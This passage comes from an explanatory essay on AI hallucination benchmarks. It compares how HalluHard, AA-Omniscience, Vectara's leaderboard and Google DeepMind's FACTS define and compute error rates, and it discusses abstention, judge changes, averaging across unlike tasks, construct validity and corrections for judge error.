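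*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions based on the answers, so each conversation has three turns. Outside programming, the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. A judge extracts the claims, searches for the cited sources, and reads their full text where it can. It then checks whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

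In one of the paper's examples, the tested model cited the right source for a claim about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA actually requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that only checked that the cited source exists would have missed the error.

HalluHard measures a third property, whether the source a model cites supports its claim. This differs from factual correctness because a true claim with a wrong citation fails. It also differs from context adherence because, without web search, the model has no supplied documents to adhere to.

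AA-Omniscience counts wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model did not answer correctly. By this measure, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, looked much better in 2026 than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives it a rate of 28.1%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 63.6% for Fable 5. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the published figures:

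| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 25.1% | 65.4% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 28.1% | 63.6% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 21% | 22% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of attempted questions | 45% | about 25% |

GLM-5.2 and Fable 5 gave wrong answers to almost the same share of questions. GLM-5.2 has the lower hallucination rate because it attempted only 47% of the questions and abstained from most of those it could not answer. When it attempted a question, it was wrong nearly twice as often as Fable 5.

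HalluHard's rate resembles the one in the last row, because it is the number of unsupported claims divided by the number of claims a model made. Fan and colleagues tested earlier models from both companies without web search and found the opposite order, with GLM-4.7 at 77.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 60.0%. These are different models, so the reversal could partly reflect changes between generations. But Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 appear on both benchmarks, and their order also reverses. Gemini had the higher rate on AA-Omniscience, 88% against 81%, but the lower rate on HalluHard, 61.9% against 64.8% for GPT-5 with reasoning and 71.8% without.

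Abstention probably explains much of the disagreement. AA-Omniscience encourages models to abstain, and a short question gives them an obvious chance to do so. In HalluHard, models are asked to write explanations with citations. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained far more often than in long answers. A model's caution on short questions may therefore do little to reduce unsupported details in an essay.

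The effect of model size also differs between benchmarks. On HalluHard, larger models in the GPT-5 family hallucinated less: the rate was 85.1% for the smallest, 75.9% for the next and 71.8% for the standard model. On the first version of the benchmark by Jackson and colleagues, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Such a small model cannot know the answers to many difficult professional questions, so it must have abstained from nearly all the ones it didn't know.

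AA-Omniscience and HalluHard measure different behaviors, so their rates should not be treated as measures of one general tendency to hallucinate. AA-Omniscience is more relevant to a developer who wants an assistant that admits ignorance on factual questions, and HalluHard is more relevant to one who wants reports with reliable citations.

A rate can also change substantially within a single benchmark. For Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, arrowtsx.dev gave 48% in June 2026, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave 55% at launch, compared with 63.6% in September. The launch figures included a net score of 40 (correct minus wrong answers), which with a rate of 55% implies that about 61% of answers were correct and 21% were wrong. By September, 65% were correct and 22% wrong. The share of wrong answers hardly changed, but the rate rose by nearly nine points because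 it is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, and these fell from about 39% to 35% of the total.

It is unclear why the model's accuracy changed, but part of the reason may be that the tested system used more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported at launch that Anthropic's safety filters routed 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A change in those filters or in the older model's role could change the score reported for "Fable 5".

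### When the documents or the judge change

Vectara, which sells search and RAG software, runs one of the best-known leaderboards for context adherence, the *Hallucination Leaderboard*. It reports how often models add something a document doesn't support when summarising it. Vectara replaced the original judge, a small model called HHEM-1.0, with HHEM-2.1, and kept the old ranking on a separate page. It later introduced a new leaderboard with a larger and "significantly more challenging" set of documents, because it wanted a test that reflected newer models.

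Changing the judge or the documents can change a model's error rate even when the model stays the same. A stricter judge finds more errors in the same summaries, and models make more errors when they summarize harder documents. A plot of a company's models over time that combines scores from both leaderboards will mix these effects with real progress. Separating them would require running the same models on both sets of documents and scoring all the summaries with both judges.

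Artificial Analysis did something similar when it revised AA-Omniscience in October 2026. It removed questions that had become too easy and published the old and new net scores of the same models side by side. Most models scored lower, and Artificial Analysis says this "reflects the dataset change, not model regression".

The revision affects some measures more than others. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 200 wrong and abstains from 100. If the testers remove 400 easy questions, all of which the model had answered correctly, its results change as follows:

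| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 70% | 50% |
| Net score | 50 | 17 |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | 67% | 67% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 20% | 33% |

The AA-Omniscience rate stays the same because its denominator excludes correct answers. A rate over all questions rises by two-thirds, although the model has given no new wrong answers.

The same page has the clearest evidence of comparable scores from any benchmark in this section. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points. The high correlation shows that the two sets put models in nearly the same order, but it would be just as high if every model scored 20 points lower on the private questions. The small average difference makes such a shift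 very unlikely. Together, these results are good evidence that the two sets are interchangeable for net scores. However, both sets contain the same kind of question, so agreement between them is much easier to achieve than agreement between, say, trivia and summaries.

Websites often put less comparable numbers next to each other. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) lists rates from Vectara and AA-Omniscience on one page, though it warns readers that AA-Omniscience "measures something different: calibration". The warning is right, but "calibration" is slightly inaccurate, because AA-Omniscience measures whether a model abstains when it doesn't know and doesn't compare stated probabilities with results.

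### Averages over unlike tasks

HalluHard's overall rate averages four subjects. It counts claims in law, research and medicine, but whole responses in programming, where it flags a response if it contains at least one invented package, import or function call. Fan and colleagues chose whole responses for programming because a function may be defined elsewhere in the same response, so a judge that searched the web for that function alone would wrongly report it as invented.

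The 60.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 is the average of 44.8% for law, 84.0% for research, 85.6% for medicine and 25.7% for programming. Because these rates don't all use the same unit, the average is neither a share of claims nor a share of responses. The judge's procedure and the kind of error also differ, so the low programming rate doesn't show that the model invents functions less often than it misquotes papers. In later turns of a conversation, rates rose where models had to cite sources, partly because models repeated their earlier false references, but fell in programming, where the follow-up questions tended to be narrower.

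Google DeepMind's FACTS suite combines even more varied tests. Its overall score averages a model's accuracy on four tasks: keeping to a document, answering from memory, answering with web search, and answering questions about images. Averaging only the first two, using the scores given earlier, would give 50.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 46.7% for o3. These averages are close even though each model is far better than the other at one of the two tasks.

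Weighting the tests equally in an average also doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking. If models' scores range from 20% to 70% on memory but only from 65% to 75% on images, the memory test will largely decide the order. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, written for journalists, looks at the results of separate tests instead. It notes that accuracy on the image tasks was below 50% and recommends that people review every AI-generated image description. It also suggests checking how often a model hedges, since a cautious model may suit a newsroom better than one that always answers.

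Averages of unlike things can still be useful. Doctors add up scores for five signs, including heart rate and breathing, to get a newborn baby's Apgar score. The signs don't have to rise and fall together, because the total summarises the baby's condition rather than measuring a single trait. A FACTS average is useful in the same way to someone who needs all four abilities about equally. For a developer who never uses images, an average without the image test is more useful.

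### Do the benchmarks measure hallucination?

All these comparisons raise the question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about what it is meant to measure. Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

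Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the parts of a broad concept separately and controlling for unrelated abilities. For example, if a benchmark demands a strict output format, its designers should test separately whether models can produce that format. The advice also applies to measuring hallucination. Fan and colleagues object that tests of context adherence partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to use only the context. One could make a similar objection to HalluHard, where a model can lose points because it is bad at producing citations.

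Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that researchers should work out a theory before they design a test. A nomological network is a map of how a concept should relate to other concepts and to observable results. For hallucination, such a map might predict that false answers from memory become rarer as a model's knowledge grows, while unsupported additions to a summary depend more on careful reading. If so, there is no reason to expect one score to describe both. Freiesleben's example is reasoning, not hallucination, and nobody has yet tested a map of this kind for the benchmarks in this section.

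Correlations between benchmarks offer a partial check. A test has convergent validity if its results agree closely with those of other tests of the same concept, and discriminant validity if they agree less closely with those of tests of different concepts. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They removed eight benchmarks that were saturated or too sensitive to output format, grouped the rest by concept, and compared how each pair of benchmarks ranked the models.

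Many groups of benchmarks failed the check. Benchmarks for bias often ranked the models quite differently from one another, as did benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. Knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as well as the benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Some individual tests also seemed to measure something other than their label. In one question from a well-known bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons poorly, and accuracy on this test correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

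None of the 11 concepts was hallucination, so the results don't show how well hallucination benchmarks would do. But they do suggest checking whether a Correctness score on trivia mainly reflects how much a model knows, and whether a Context Adherence score on DROP mainly reflects how well it does arithmetic.

Two benchmarks with the same kind of scoring can agree for reasons that have little to do with what they are supposed to measure. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how closely two benchmarks agreed from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format, such as multiple choice or free responses scored by a judge model. The coefficient was 0.275 for shared format and 0.138 for shared concept. When the researchers classified formats only as judge-scored or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

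Galileo's two scores use the same judge and the same method. If models that do well on Correctness also do well on Context Adherence, they may have one underlying strength, or they may all write in a style that the judge scores highly. A developer could find out which by having people score both properties for the same models. If the judge's Correctness ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the human Correctness ranking and 0.4 with the judge's own Context Adherence ranking, the Correctness score tracks correctness. If the correlations were swapped, it would mostly reflect the judge's bias.

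Desai and colleagues caution that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which may make strong models do well on almost everything. They also don't treat every weak correlation as a fault, because a concept such as safety may have several parts. Even a perfect correlation between two scores would not make their levels comparable. If three models have hallucination rates of 5%, 10% and 15% on one benchmark and 45%, 50% and 55% on another, the rankings are identical, but a rate of 15% is the highest of the three on the first benchmark and would be far below the lowest on the second.

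### Comparisons that hold up

The safest comparison is between systems tested on the same questions with the same metric, judge and instructions, because difficulty and the definition of an error are then the same for every system. Fan and colleagues, for example, ran the same models with and without web search. On research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning, and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell much less for GPT-5.2 (from 73.8% to 51.6%) than for Claude (from 83.9% to 29.5%).

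Even here, the difference between the two models needs careful interpretation. Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models could not open from the links. Claude's rate may be lower partly because it cited sources that were easier to read. The judge's error rate can also differ between models, as in Fiedler's biology test, where that difference put the weaker model ahead.

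Rates from different tasks become comparable once people have labelled a sample from each task and the developer has corrected each rate with its own error rates. Take the judge from the start of this section, which flags 80% of hallucinated answers and 10% of clean ones with documents, and 60% and 5% without. Suppose it flags 18% of a chatbot's answers on both tasks. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives

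with documents: (18 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 11%

without documents: (18 − 5)/(60 − 5) = 24%

The two tasks had equal scores, but their corrected hallucination rates differed by a factor of two. These rates are comparable only if the annotators use the same definition of hallucination for both tasks and both rates count the same unit, either claims or responses.

A difference between corrected rates still doesn't show what caused it, because one set of questions may be harder. A company that wants to know whether documents help its chatbot should ask the same questions with and without them, and have people label a sample of both sets of answers for factual correctness. Context Adherence can't be used to compare the two sets, because the answers given without documents have no context to adhere to.
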